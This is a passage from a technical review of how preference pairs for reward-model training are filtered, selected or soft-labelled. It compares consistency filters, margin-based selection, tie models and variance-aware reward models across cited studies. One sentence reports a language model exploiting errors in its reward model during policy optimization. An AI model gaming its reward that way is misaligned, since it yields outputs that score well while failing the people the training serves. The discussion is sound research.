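Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study how much damage an imperfect reward model does. They measure this by regret, the average true reward lost when the reward model is used to choose the response. A small scoring error might change the choice when two responses are nearly tied for best, but not when the best response is far ahead of the others.

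Their margin condition limits how often near-ties occur. For any t between 0 and 0.5, the best response may be within t of a 50% chance of winning on at most a share c·t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts, where c is a constant. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means fewer near-ties. If ε is the reward model's squared error, the paper proves that regret is at most a constant times

ε^(1/(3 − 2α))

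Without the condition, the exponent is 1/3. The bound for the same reward model is much tighter when preferences are clear. With ε = 0.001 and constants ignored, it is 0.1 without the condition, 0.03 at α = 0.5 and 0.01 at α = 0.75, and it approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1.

The theorem supports filtering only if deleting close pairs makes the reward model more accurate, which is a separate question. Its condition concerns the prompts and responses the reward model will have to judge, not the pairs in its training set, so removing close pairs from training doesn't make close choices rarer later.

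Luo and colleagues simulated how ambiguous labels affect regret. They generated 16,384 training comparisons from a known reward function. In between 10% and 80% of them, they replaced the true probability of preferring the first option with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. They then trained a small neural network and tested it on clean data. As the share of ambiguous labels grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run.

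The researchers take this as support for careful data curation and possibly for filtering out ambiguous samples. However, their simulation gave comparisons near-random labels regardless of how far apart the two options were. When two options have nearly equal rewards, a split verdict is accurate information. The experiment therefore shows the harm from unreliable labels on clear pairs, but it didn't test whether removing the affected comparisons would have helped.

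### Are the surviving labels more accurate?

The most practical argument for filtering is that the labels it keeps are more often right. The best evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which applied an agreement filter to a pool of tens of millions of public preference pairs, mostly labelled by other models. It used two reward models, one trained only on labels that people had verified and the other mainly on labels from language models that had seen similar human-labelled examples. The filter kept a pair's original label if the first reward model agreed with it and either the second reward model or a group of language-model judges did too. The paper also tested reversing the labels on discarded pairs.

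The developers then asked people to judge random samples of the kept and reversed pairs. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. The same test with other reward models gave these results:

| Reward models used in the filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
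| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained mainly on language-model labels | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| The last two together | 86% | 92% |

Most of the accuracy came from one good reward model, and requiring agreement added little by itself. The two older models did no better together than the larger one did alone, and the newer pair gained only two to four points over the model trained on human-verified labels. A simple order swap doesn't use human-verified labels, and it left many wrong labels in place for Shaik and colleagues' small judges, so the 86% figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

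The check also doesn't show how much the filter improved the labels and how much it selected easier pairs. Reward models and people are both more likely to agree when one response is obviously better. The developers didn't report agreement for unfiltered pairs or for pairs with similar margins, so some of the 86% could come from a larger share of easy comparisons.

The 92% figure complicates the case for discarding. If people nearly always prefer the other response, the pair has a clear winner and a wrong label. Correcting the label keeps information that deletion would lose. In an earlier round of the project that combined human and language-model checks, the average benchmark score rose from 72 with the original data to 79 after filtering, and to 83 when the developers added back pairs with their labels reversed. Filtering without any human guidance reached only 74. Checks by good judges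 clearly helped, but they helped most when the developers used them to correct labels as well as to remove pairs.

### Who and what the filter leaves out

The comparisons that survive filtering may not represent the original data, even if all their labels are right. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, raise this problem for Bernheim and Rangel's rule. They accept that people who choose the same option under every framing reveal what they prefer, but the rule yields no information about people whose choices change with the framing.

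They give the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, the 40% who opt in would allow it under either policy, the 35% who opt out would always refuse, and the remaining 25% follow the default. Among the consistent customers, 40 out of 75, or 53%, prefer to allow it. Among all customers, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, depending on what the other 25% want.

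In practice, consistent and inconsistent choosers can have different preferences. When Goldin and Reck studied enrolment in a company pension plan, they found a strong positive relationship between being swayed by the default and preferring to enrol. Counting only the consistent employees would understate the share of employees who wanted the plan.

A consistency filter can also favour one group of annotators over another. Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones, but the filter keeps 80% of the first group's verdicts and only 60% of the second group's. The filtered data will favour short answers by 57% to 43%, although the annotators were evenly divided, and this can happen even if every label is correct.

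Goldin and Reck suggest correcting for such differences by comparing consistent and inconsistent people who are otherwise similar. A developer could likewise give surviving pairs more weight if they resemble the pairs the filter removed. This works only if, among similar cases, consistency is unrelated to which response people prefer. It also fails where almost no similar pairs survive, which is likely for very close comparisons under a strict filter.

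### The shift in harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues found a shift of this kind in PluriHarms. They split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2-point difference as the effect of filtering.

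The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

To measure consistency, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. They did not test whether ratings stayed the same when a prompt was reworded or repeated. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a person who rates every privacy question at 90 will count as more consistent than someone who separates harmless privacy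 questions from dangerous ones. The filter may therefore remove some of the people who draw the finest distinctions.

Supporters of filtering can reasonably reply that keeping everyone also skews the data. If the less consistent annotators had no real opinion, their ratings made the average too lenient, and removing them corrects that. Ghafouri and colleagues add that age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a filter would not just exclude a demographic group. But if the less consistent annotators did hold more permissive views and expressed them unsteadily, removing them excludes one side of a real disagreement. We can't tell from the PluriHarms ratings which is true. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would help.

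Ghafouri and colleagues do not recommend discarding every unstable comparison. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they regard this as a weak preference and consider it defensible to train on. They warn that filtering before training may remove valid information along with noise, and they suggest giving doubtful ratings less weight as a gentler option. They did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether either filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better one.

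## The case for keeping close comparisons

A reward model gains little from a comparison whose label everyone can predict. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) likens such a comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The paper uses this analogy to explain why developers shouldn't spend annotators' time on obvious comparisons. Close comparisons have less predictable labels, and a consistency filter removes them more often.

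### How much a model can learn from one label

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of observations determines the unknown numbers in a model. With one unknown number, the variance of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the total information.

Shen and colleagues apply this to a linear Bradley-Terry model. The model describes each response by a list of features, such as its number of correct facts and its length, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are the unknown numbers. If z is the list of differences between the two responses' features, one label contributes

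p(1 − p) zzᵀ

Here p is the probability that the first response wins, and zzᵀ is the matrix of products of every two entries in z. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for evenly matched responses to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, while zzᵀ has large entries when the responses differ a lot. A label is therefore most informative when the outcome is uncertain and the responses are very different.

The same p(1 − p) appeared in the case for discarding as the variance of a training update. Updates on obvious pairs are steady because the reward model already predicts the label and has little to correct. But if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, 100 close pairs still give a more precise estimate of the weights than 100 obvious pairs with equally large feature differences. This doesn't hold for labels from annotators who have no preference but answer anyway, or from a judge that picks whichever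 response comes first.

### Near-duplicates and trade-offs

Two responses can be close in quality because they are nearly the same, or because they differ greatly but their merits cancel out. Comparing near-duplicates provides very little Fisher information, while comparing responses with different, offsetting merits provides a lot.

Suppose people value each extra correct fact at 2 and each paragraph saved at 1. The table compares three pairs. Its last column gives the total information about the two weights, which is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared differences.

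| Pair | Extra facts in A | Paragraphs saved by A | Margin | Share choosing A | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| Trade-off | 1 | −2 | 0 | 50% | 1.25 |
| Clear win | 1 | 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.09 |

If 100 people judge the trade-off and split evenly, the developer learns that a fact is worth about two paragraphs. The standard error of the margin is 0.2, so with a paragraph valued at 1, a fact is worth 2, give or take 0.2. If 98 of 100 people choose A in the clear win, the developer learns much less about the relative value of facts and paragraphs. Weights of 2 for a fact and 1 for a paragraph fit that result, but so do 3 and 0.5, which make a fact worth six paragraphs, and 1 and 1.5, which make it worth less than one.

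From an even split on a trade-off between facts and brevity, the developer can learn the ratio of the two weights but not their overall size, because weights of 4 and 2 produce the same split as weights of 2 and 1. To learn the size, the developer needs pairs with a visible margin. An even split can also arise because half the people care mostly about facts and the other half mostly about brevity, and one set of weights can't represent both groups.

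If responses differ in only one feature, trade-offs are impossible and every close pair is nearly a duplicate. A pair then provides no information at a margin of 0 and the most at a margin of about 2.4, where 92% of people agree. The formula therefore supports keeping pairs that involve trade-offs, but not a dataset made up only of close pairs.

A consistency filter can't separate near-duplicates from trade-offs, because both pass about equally often when the judge is unbiased. A filter that requires five matching verdicts keeps about 6% of each, compared with 91% of the clear wins. Discarding the near-duplicates loses almost no information. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that if all the responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, a developer can't learn some of the weights from them, however many comparisons people make. But the filter also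 discards most of the trade-offs, which are the best evidence about how people weigh one merit against another.

### Which margins active selection favours

In active learning, a developer uses the current model to decide which examples people should label next. Several recent studies apply this to preference pairs, and they differ on how close the chosen pairs should be.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, using responses from three language models. After each batch of labels, they retrained a small reward model and chose the next batch. One rule picked the pairs with predicted probabilities nearest 50%, and another picked those with the largest predicted reward difference. Both did worse than D-optimal selection, which maximizes the determinant of the batch's total information. The determinant is large only if the batch is informative about every combination of features,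 so a batch with many copies of the same comparison scores badly.

Reward models trained on the D-optimal batches ranked new responses more accurately and were better at picking the best of 500 responses. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good dataset combines varied responses with "moderate reward differences". The labels came from an existing reward model rather than people, so the experiment did not test what happens when annotators have no clear view.

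Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour closer pairs because they want to identify the right winner in every pair. They criticize D-optimal selection for considering how uncertain a margin is but not whether that uncertainty leaves the winner in doubt. If a margin plausibly lies between 1 and 5, the estimate is rough, but the winner is clear because the whole range is above zero. A range of −0.3 to 0.5 is much narrower but includes zero, so either response could be the winner. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated margin from half the width of the range. This gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the second, so people label the second pair next.

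They also prove that this can save many labels. For example, suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a margin of 1 and the other has a margin of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that always picks the most uncertain margin needs about 10,000 labels to find every winner, while their rule needs about 200, about half of which go to the close pair. In a preference dataset with one label per pair, that label isn't enough to settle such a close comparison, so the reward model has to combine it with related pairs.

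Collecting more labels for a close pair does not always help. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose comparisons by expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the label minus the part that would remain if the reward function were known. Suppose half of the plausible reward models give option A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, and a label should provide an expected 0.53 bits of information about which models are right. If all the models predict 50%, the expected gain is zero, because the developer already knows that people are evenly split. Zhou and Biyik tested their method on simulated control tasks, not language models.

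Han and colleagues choose pairs before anyone has labelled them. They prove that the shortfall of a DPO-trained model depends on how well the chosen pairs cover the differences that matter to its final behaviour. They assume bounded rewards and absorb p(1 − p) into a constant, so their selection rule depends on how the responses differ but not on the margin.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a selected half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset, and another model on an arbitrary half. GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with the dataset's own, and it preferred the model's answers more often when the model was trained on the selected half. The researchers found the same when they selected 60% of the pairs.

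None of these methods favours the largest margins or simply takes the closest pairs. Taking the closest pairs was one of the weaker strategies in Shen and colleagues' tests.

### Training on the smallest reward gaps

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reverse a margin filter by keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which they use to train other models. They measure each gap with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, subtracting the implicit reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one.

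The tests used SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human-labelled pairs, and three synthetic datasets of 61,000 to 100,000 pairs. The baselines were the full data, a random tenth, and tenths chosen by three other methods. One favoured text that is hard to compress, another variety, and the third large margins with low uncertainty.

The table gives the main results in percent. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. The DPO figures are win rates against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for length.

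| Dataset | RewardBench: small gaps | Random tenth | Full data | DPO: small gaps | Random tenth | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Qi and colleagues state that their reward models beat full-data training in over 67.5% of cases, but the share is smaller in their published scores. Across RewardBench's four categories and the total for each dataset, the selected data did better than the full data in 11 of 20 comparisons, including only one of the four totals. With DPO, it did better in seven of eight, counting win rates without the length correction as well. But the random tenth also did better than the full data in four of those eight, so part of the DPO advantage may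 come from training on less data.

The comparison with a random tenth is fairer, and training on the small-gap pairs gave better results on every dataset, by 1.3 to 4.0 points on the RewardBench totals and 0.8 to 2.0 points in DPO win rates. The effect varied by subject. On Skywork, the small-gap reward model scored 78% on RewardBench's harder chat comparisons, compared with 64% for the random tenth and 69% for the full data. On reasoning, it scored 61%, below the random tenth's 63% and far below the full data's 84%.

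A small implicit gap also doesn't mean that two responses are close in quality. *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between implicit margins and margins from an external reward model. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. The paper takes the opposite approach to Qi and colleagues and gives low priority to any pair with a low margin from any source.

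Huang, Wu and colleagues also found that the two measures often contradict each other (*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, 2025). They use this disagreement to select data, choosing pairs whose external margin is large compared with the current model's implicit margin. One response in these pairs is clearly better, but the model hasn't yet learned to favour it. They report better results than with earlier selection measures across several base models and training objectives.

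Qi and colleagues' gains are therefore evidence for training on pairs that are hard for a particular model. Some of these pairs involve true trade-offs, but in others the better response may be obvious to a person. The benefit of hard pairs is also disputed, since other researchers found that they harm DPO.

### Hard pairs or wrong labels?

A pair can also have a low gap because its label is wrong. If response A is much better but the dataset records B as the winner, a good model will give the pair a large negative gap.

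The usual argument for small gaps is that they produce stronger training updates, but this also makes labelling errors more harmful. In DPO, the strength of an update is proportional to one minus the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. This factor is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.95 at a margin of −3. Mislabelled pairs therefore produce some of the strongest updates, and these move the model in the wrong direction.

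Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute size. A pair with a gap of −3 comes before a pair with a gap of 0, so they first select the pairs whose labels conflict most with the selecting model's judgement. They call negative gaps undesirable, and their argument that small gaps give the strongest updates assumes that no gaps are negative. They do not report how many of the selected labels were wrong. In an extreme case, if a tenth of the labels were wrong and the selecting model judged every pair correctly, the selected tenth could all be mislabelled.

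This didn't happen, since the selected data beat a random sample. But one result suggests that the very lowest gaps are harmful. When the researchers kept only the lowest 5% of SHP, the RewardBench total was 63%, compared with 71% for the lowest 10%. Too little data is unlikely to explain the difference, because that 5% is about 19,000 pairs and about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for 73%, although the datasets also differ in quality.

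Contradicted labels need checking because they are often wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* showed that people agreed with the reversed labels. A developer could rank pairs by absolute gap to avoid the most strongly contradicted labels, but would also lose pairs where the label is right and the selecting model is wrong.

### Building hard pairs with known answers

In an earlier project, *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem by generating their own wrong answers. They wanted to train judges that would not favour a response for its attractive style, so they asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for polished responses with serious faults and paired these with sound ones. A sample in their prompt describes the kookaburra convincingly but says the bird is native to Korea. Other bad responses answered a similar but different question.

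The researchers then used agreement between judges to remove pairs rather than keep them. Two judges, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3 model trained on existing preference data, compared the responses, and the researchers discarded as too easy every pair that both judged correctly. Together with checks for poor responses, this removed about 60% of the examples and left 8,504.

To guard against wrong labels, GPT-4 checked that the responses with planted errors were incorrect and, for the off-topic responses, that the two questions were really different. GPT-4 had also written many of the bad responses, so the check was not fully independent.

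Adding the data to an existing reward model raised its score on RewardBench's harder chat comparisons from 65.1% to 80.7%. Its safety and reasoning scores also rose, but its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. On 24 trials that tested whether the model preferred familiar facts to following the instruction, accuracy fell from 92% to 58%. The researchers warn that examples chosen to counter one bias can introduce the opposite one, and they recommend using the data only alongside other preference data.

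In most of these pairs, one response contains a serious error, so the two are not close in quality. They are hard to compare only for a judge that misses the error. An order-swap filter could discard such a pair, or keep it with the wrong label if the judge prefers the flawed but polished response in both orders. Park and colleagues didn't train a model without their difficulty filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from discarding easy examples.

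### Training on the verdicts that flipped

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reverse the consistency filter most directly, in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. They asked a Llama 3.1 model to judge pairs of answers in both orders, using pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. They kept only the pairs on which the model's verdict changed and used them to train judges. They did the same with multiple-choice questions by rearranging the options.

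The researchers took the training labels from the recorded human votes and the answer keys, not from the unstable verdicts, so a flip only identified a comparison that the model needed to train on.

Zheng and colleagues build on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose a judge always picks the first response, so it is right only when the better response comes first. If each order forms its own group, all the answers in a group get the same reward and the judge learns nothing. Their method puts both orders in one group, so the right answers get a higher reward than the wrong ones. It also adds 1 to the reward when the verdicts in the two orders match and subtracts 1 when they don't.

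For the Llama model, accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 60% to 78%, and consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after an order swap, rose from 25% to 88%. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 35% to 57% and consistency from 35% to 58%. Ordinary GRPO had already reached 76% accuracy and 81% consistency on MT-Bench, so most of the gain there came from reinforcement learning with correct answers rather than from the new method.

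The reward can also favour consistency over accuracy. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, a judge that is wrong in both orders earns an average of 0, while a judge that is right in only one order earns −1. Being right in both orders still earns the most, at 2.

These experiments show that comparisons that a consistency filter discards can be useful when a separate source supplies the label. They don't show that such comparisons are better training data than stable ones, because the researchers varied the rewards and the number of orders but did not train a judge on stable or randomly chosen pairs. The researchers also treated the Chatbot Arena votes as correct answers, although a vote on a close pair can be nearly random.

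## The case for recording uncertainty instead of filtering

Zheng and colleagues needed human votes to label the comparisons on which their judge's verdict flipped, but the flip itself can also supply the label. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that the vote share shows how small the gap between two responses is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins a share p of the verdicts has a margin of log(p/(1 − p)), so an even split implies a margin of zero. A developer who records that split can train the reward model to score the two responses about equally.

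### Training on a fraction instead of a winner

With a soft label, the training loss for a preference pair is

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

where t is the share of verdicts for response A and q is the predicted probability that A wins.

Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first, so A wins in one order and B in the other. The soft label is t = 0.5. If the reward model currently scores A 2 points above B, then q is 0.88 and the loss is 1.13, compared with a minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal. Training narrows the gap between the scores with a strength of q − t = 0.38. A single label for A would have widened the gap with a strength of 0.12, and deleting the pair would have left the gap uncorrected.

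The developer gets the same loss by keeping the two contradictory verdicts as separate records, each with half the usual weight. When the judge has no order bias, these labels are right on average. If A has a 60% chance of winning each verdict, 36% of such pairs get t = 1, 48% get 0.5 and 16% get 0, so the average label is 0.6.

### Do soft labels help in practice?

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, tested soft labels on classification tasks, not preference pairs. The tasks were rating the politeness of a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and naming the object in an ambiguous image. For each task, they trained one set of small classifiers on the full distribution of annotators' answers and another on the majority answer.

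Soft labels reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the annotators' answers and the predictions by 32% for images, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs. The paper's abstract gives 32% as the average, but these three figures average 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two tasks.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on preference pairs with several verdicts each. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model on two of the paper's four datasets. PPE-P is another benchmark for reward models. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

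| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy: soft labels | Accuracy: majority labels | Brier: soft labels | Brier: majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four rows on both measures, though mostly by small amounts. On PPE-P, three of the four models, including one with soft labels, gave worse probabilities than a constant guess of 50%. Both versions used the same pairs, so the comparison shows the loss from reducing votes to a winner and doesn't test the effect of a filter.

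Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref models for policy optimization and scored the results with a larger reward model. With majority labels, quality soon fell as the language model exploited errors in its reward model. The researchers do not report such a decline with soft labels.

*ResponseRank* reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, which has four verdicts per pair. They compared two kinds of soft label with one randomly drawn verdict per pair, repeating each setup 30 times. The score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, rose by 0.5 points with one kind of soft label and fell by 0.4 with the other. Neither change was statistically significant, and *ResponseRank* concludes that soft labels can be difficult to use effectively.

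Their soft labels differed from simple vote shares, which may explain part of this result. A slight preference counted half as much as a clear one, so if all four annotators slightly preferred A, the target for A was 0.75 instead of 1. In the version that gained 0.5 points, the target could even favour the response that only a minority preferred. If three annotators clearly preferred A and one clearly preferred B, the target for B was 0.75 when the random draw picked the dissenter.

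The main method in *ResponseRank* uses agreement only to put comparisons in order. Suppose annotators agree more about pair 1 than about pair 2, and the reward model gives the recorded winners margins of s₁ and s₂. Training then maximizes

e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero. The product is large when s₁ is well above s₂ and both are well above zero. With a single pair, the product reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability.

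This method raised the RewardBench 2 score from 52.6% to 55.6%. It needs only the order of the agreement scores, not their exact values, but the order has to be fairly accurate. Shuffling half of the scores made the method perform worse than ordinary training. It also leaves out ties, which are some of the best evidence about close pairs.

### Ties as a third outcome

Chen and colleagues added ties to DPO using two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. In 1967, Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α. This gives

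P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)
P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In 1970, Davidson proposed that the chance of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν·e^(−Δ/2))
P(tie) = 2ν·e^(−Δ/2) × P(A wins)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose α = log 3, or about 1.1, and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the chance of a tie is 25% in the Rao-Kupper model and 39% in Davidson's.

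With ν = 1, Davidson's formulas simplify to P(A wins) = σ(Δ/2)² and P(tie) = 2σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2). If each of two independent verdicts favours A with probability σ(Δ/2), these are the probabilities that both favour A and that they disagree, respectively. When an unbiased judge changes its verdict after the responses are swapped, the result is therefore exactly a Davidson tie. Up to a constant factor, the training updates match those for soft labels with half the margin and a target of 0.5 for ties, so the Davidson experiments also test soft labels in DPO.

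The researchers tried both models on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Leaving out the tied pairs therefore filters the data by score margin.

Ordinary DPO had to treat the slightly better translation in each tied pair as a clear winner, and adding these pairs made its results worse. When the same pairs were added using either tie model, the trained model performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model.

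Training on ties did not raise peak quality, but it taught the models to recognize close pairs. On new translations with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs correctly identified 87% of the clear pairs and 33% of the ties. The Rao-Kupper version identified 75% and 72%. Ordinary DPO's margins on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, and a margin of 13 means near-certainty that one translation is better. The standard deviation for the Rao-Kupper version was 1.3.

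### What an even split can mean

An even split between two jokes can have several causes. Everyone may find them equally funny. Half the audience may love the first and hate the second, while the other half feels the opposite. Or the judge may pick whichever joke comes first. Soft labels and tie models assign a margin of zero in all of these cases, and also when annotators answer without having a view.

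If the cause is order bias, the error can be large. With a bias of b = 2, a pair with a true margin of 2 gets an average target of 0.74, which corresponds to a margin of only about 1. If the judge is deterministic, every pair with a margin below 2 gets a target of exactly 0.5, even though people would agree on many of them. Averaging the judge's log-odds over the two orders would cancel the bias, but two verdicts alone are not enough to recover those log-odds for a single pair.

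Disagreement between people needs a different remedy.

### Separating quality from disagreement

Fang and colleagues object that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. They instead give each response an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which describes how much its value varies. The probability that A wins is

Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A is better by 1 on average, it wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2.

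Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every r and s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two responses with the same average also split the votes evenly whatever their standard deviations. The researchers therefore add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and record whether each response lies above them. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the chance of passing each threshold, then

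s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂)
r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a joke above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the higher one, r is 0 and s is 1. If the shares for a second joke are 69% and 31%, r is still 0 but s is 2, so the second joke is more divisive. Anchors can therefore, in principle, distinguish two mediocre jokes from two that divide the audience.

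The anchor labels in the experiments came from models, however, not from a range of people. An existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored the responses, and the researchers sorted the scores into three groups. These labels add information about quality from an outside model, but they don't directly measure disagreement between people. The baselines in the main comparison did not receive this information.

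On HelpSteer3, the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 79.4% for soft labels alone and 78.7% for a model with variances but no anchors. The anchors clearly helped, but some or all of the gain may have come from the extra quality labels. The method also has no term for order bias, so it can treat a biased judge's flips as real variation.

The estimated variance can still help when choosing between responses. When Fang and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several responses, they got better results by subtracting a multiple of s from r. This favours a response that most people like over a divisive one with a slightly higher average.

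### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with a weighted set of reward models that rank responses differently. They call the set pairwise calibrated if the share of models that rank response A above response B matches the share of people who prefer A. They train the first model on the vote shares, fit each later model to the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after each addition.

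Such a set of reward models can represent patterns that a single score per response can't. Suppose a third of people rank three responses as A, B, C, another third as B, C, A, and the rest as C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can place A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best Bradley-Terry fit is 50% for every pair. Three reward models, one for each ranking, match the votes exactly.

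On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model could if it only named a winner. This is a weak comparison, because naming the winner of a pair with a 60–40 split amounts to predicting 100%, which is off by 40 points. An ordinary reward model with soft labels can predict 60% and be exactly right. The stronger reason to use several models is that a developer can train a separate language model on each and offer users a choice of answers.

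The method does not reveal who disagrees with whom. If people split evenly on two pairs, the vote shares are the same whether or not the same people side together both times. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares, so a model in the set need not represent any real group. Indifference also looks like disagreement, because every model must favour one response. If the votes came from a judge biased by the order of the responses, that bias would appear in the set as a difference of opinion.

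### Filtering criteria instead of pairs

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) addresses order bias by filtering judgments on individual criteria for consistency. A language model lists criteria for the task, then compares two pieces of code on each one. It picks a winner, declares a tie or reports that the evidence is insufficient. The system breaks tied criteria into more specific ones and repeats every judgment with the two pieces swapped. It drops the judgments that change and passes the rest to a final judge, which decides the whole comparison.

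Suppose one web page wins on layout and the other on speed in both orders, but the verdict on readability changes with the order. A filter on the overall verdict might discard the pair. Li and colleagues would drop only the readability verdict and keep the trade-off between layout and speed.

On 3,785 pairs with human labels, a single overall judgment matched the human label 60.4% of the time, and the full system matched it 66.3% of the time. The consistency filter raised accuracy from 63.6% to 64.6%, which is about 38 more matches. More than half of the total gain came from written guidance about what people value, which another model had extracted from earlier human verdicts.

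These figures measure the judge's accuracy, since the researchers did not train a reward model on its verdicts. The filter also repeats the original selection effect within each criterion, but it keeps a tie that appears in both orders, so the final judge can still receive some evidence that a pair is close.

### The cost of repeated labels

An order-swap filter already requires two verdicts per pair, so a developer using one can record split verdicts without collecting any more. Human verdicts are more expensive. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with several annotators per item are scarce, but they blame this partly on the convention of collecting one label per item. In their experiments, soft labels improved the predicted probabilities even with an average of 6.7 annotators per item.

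Soft labels from only a few people are noisy. If opinion is evenly divided, four annotators will be unanimous one time in eight, and the soft label will then show a clear preference that doesn't exist. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds the same amount, on average, to the measured error of every set of reward models. The noise therefore doesn't systematically favour the wrong set, although a developer needs enough pairs for it to average out.

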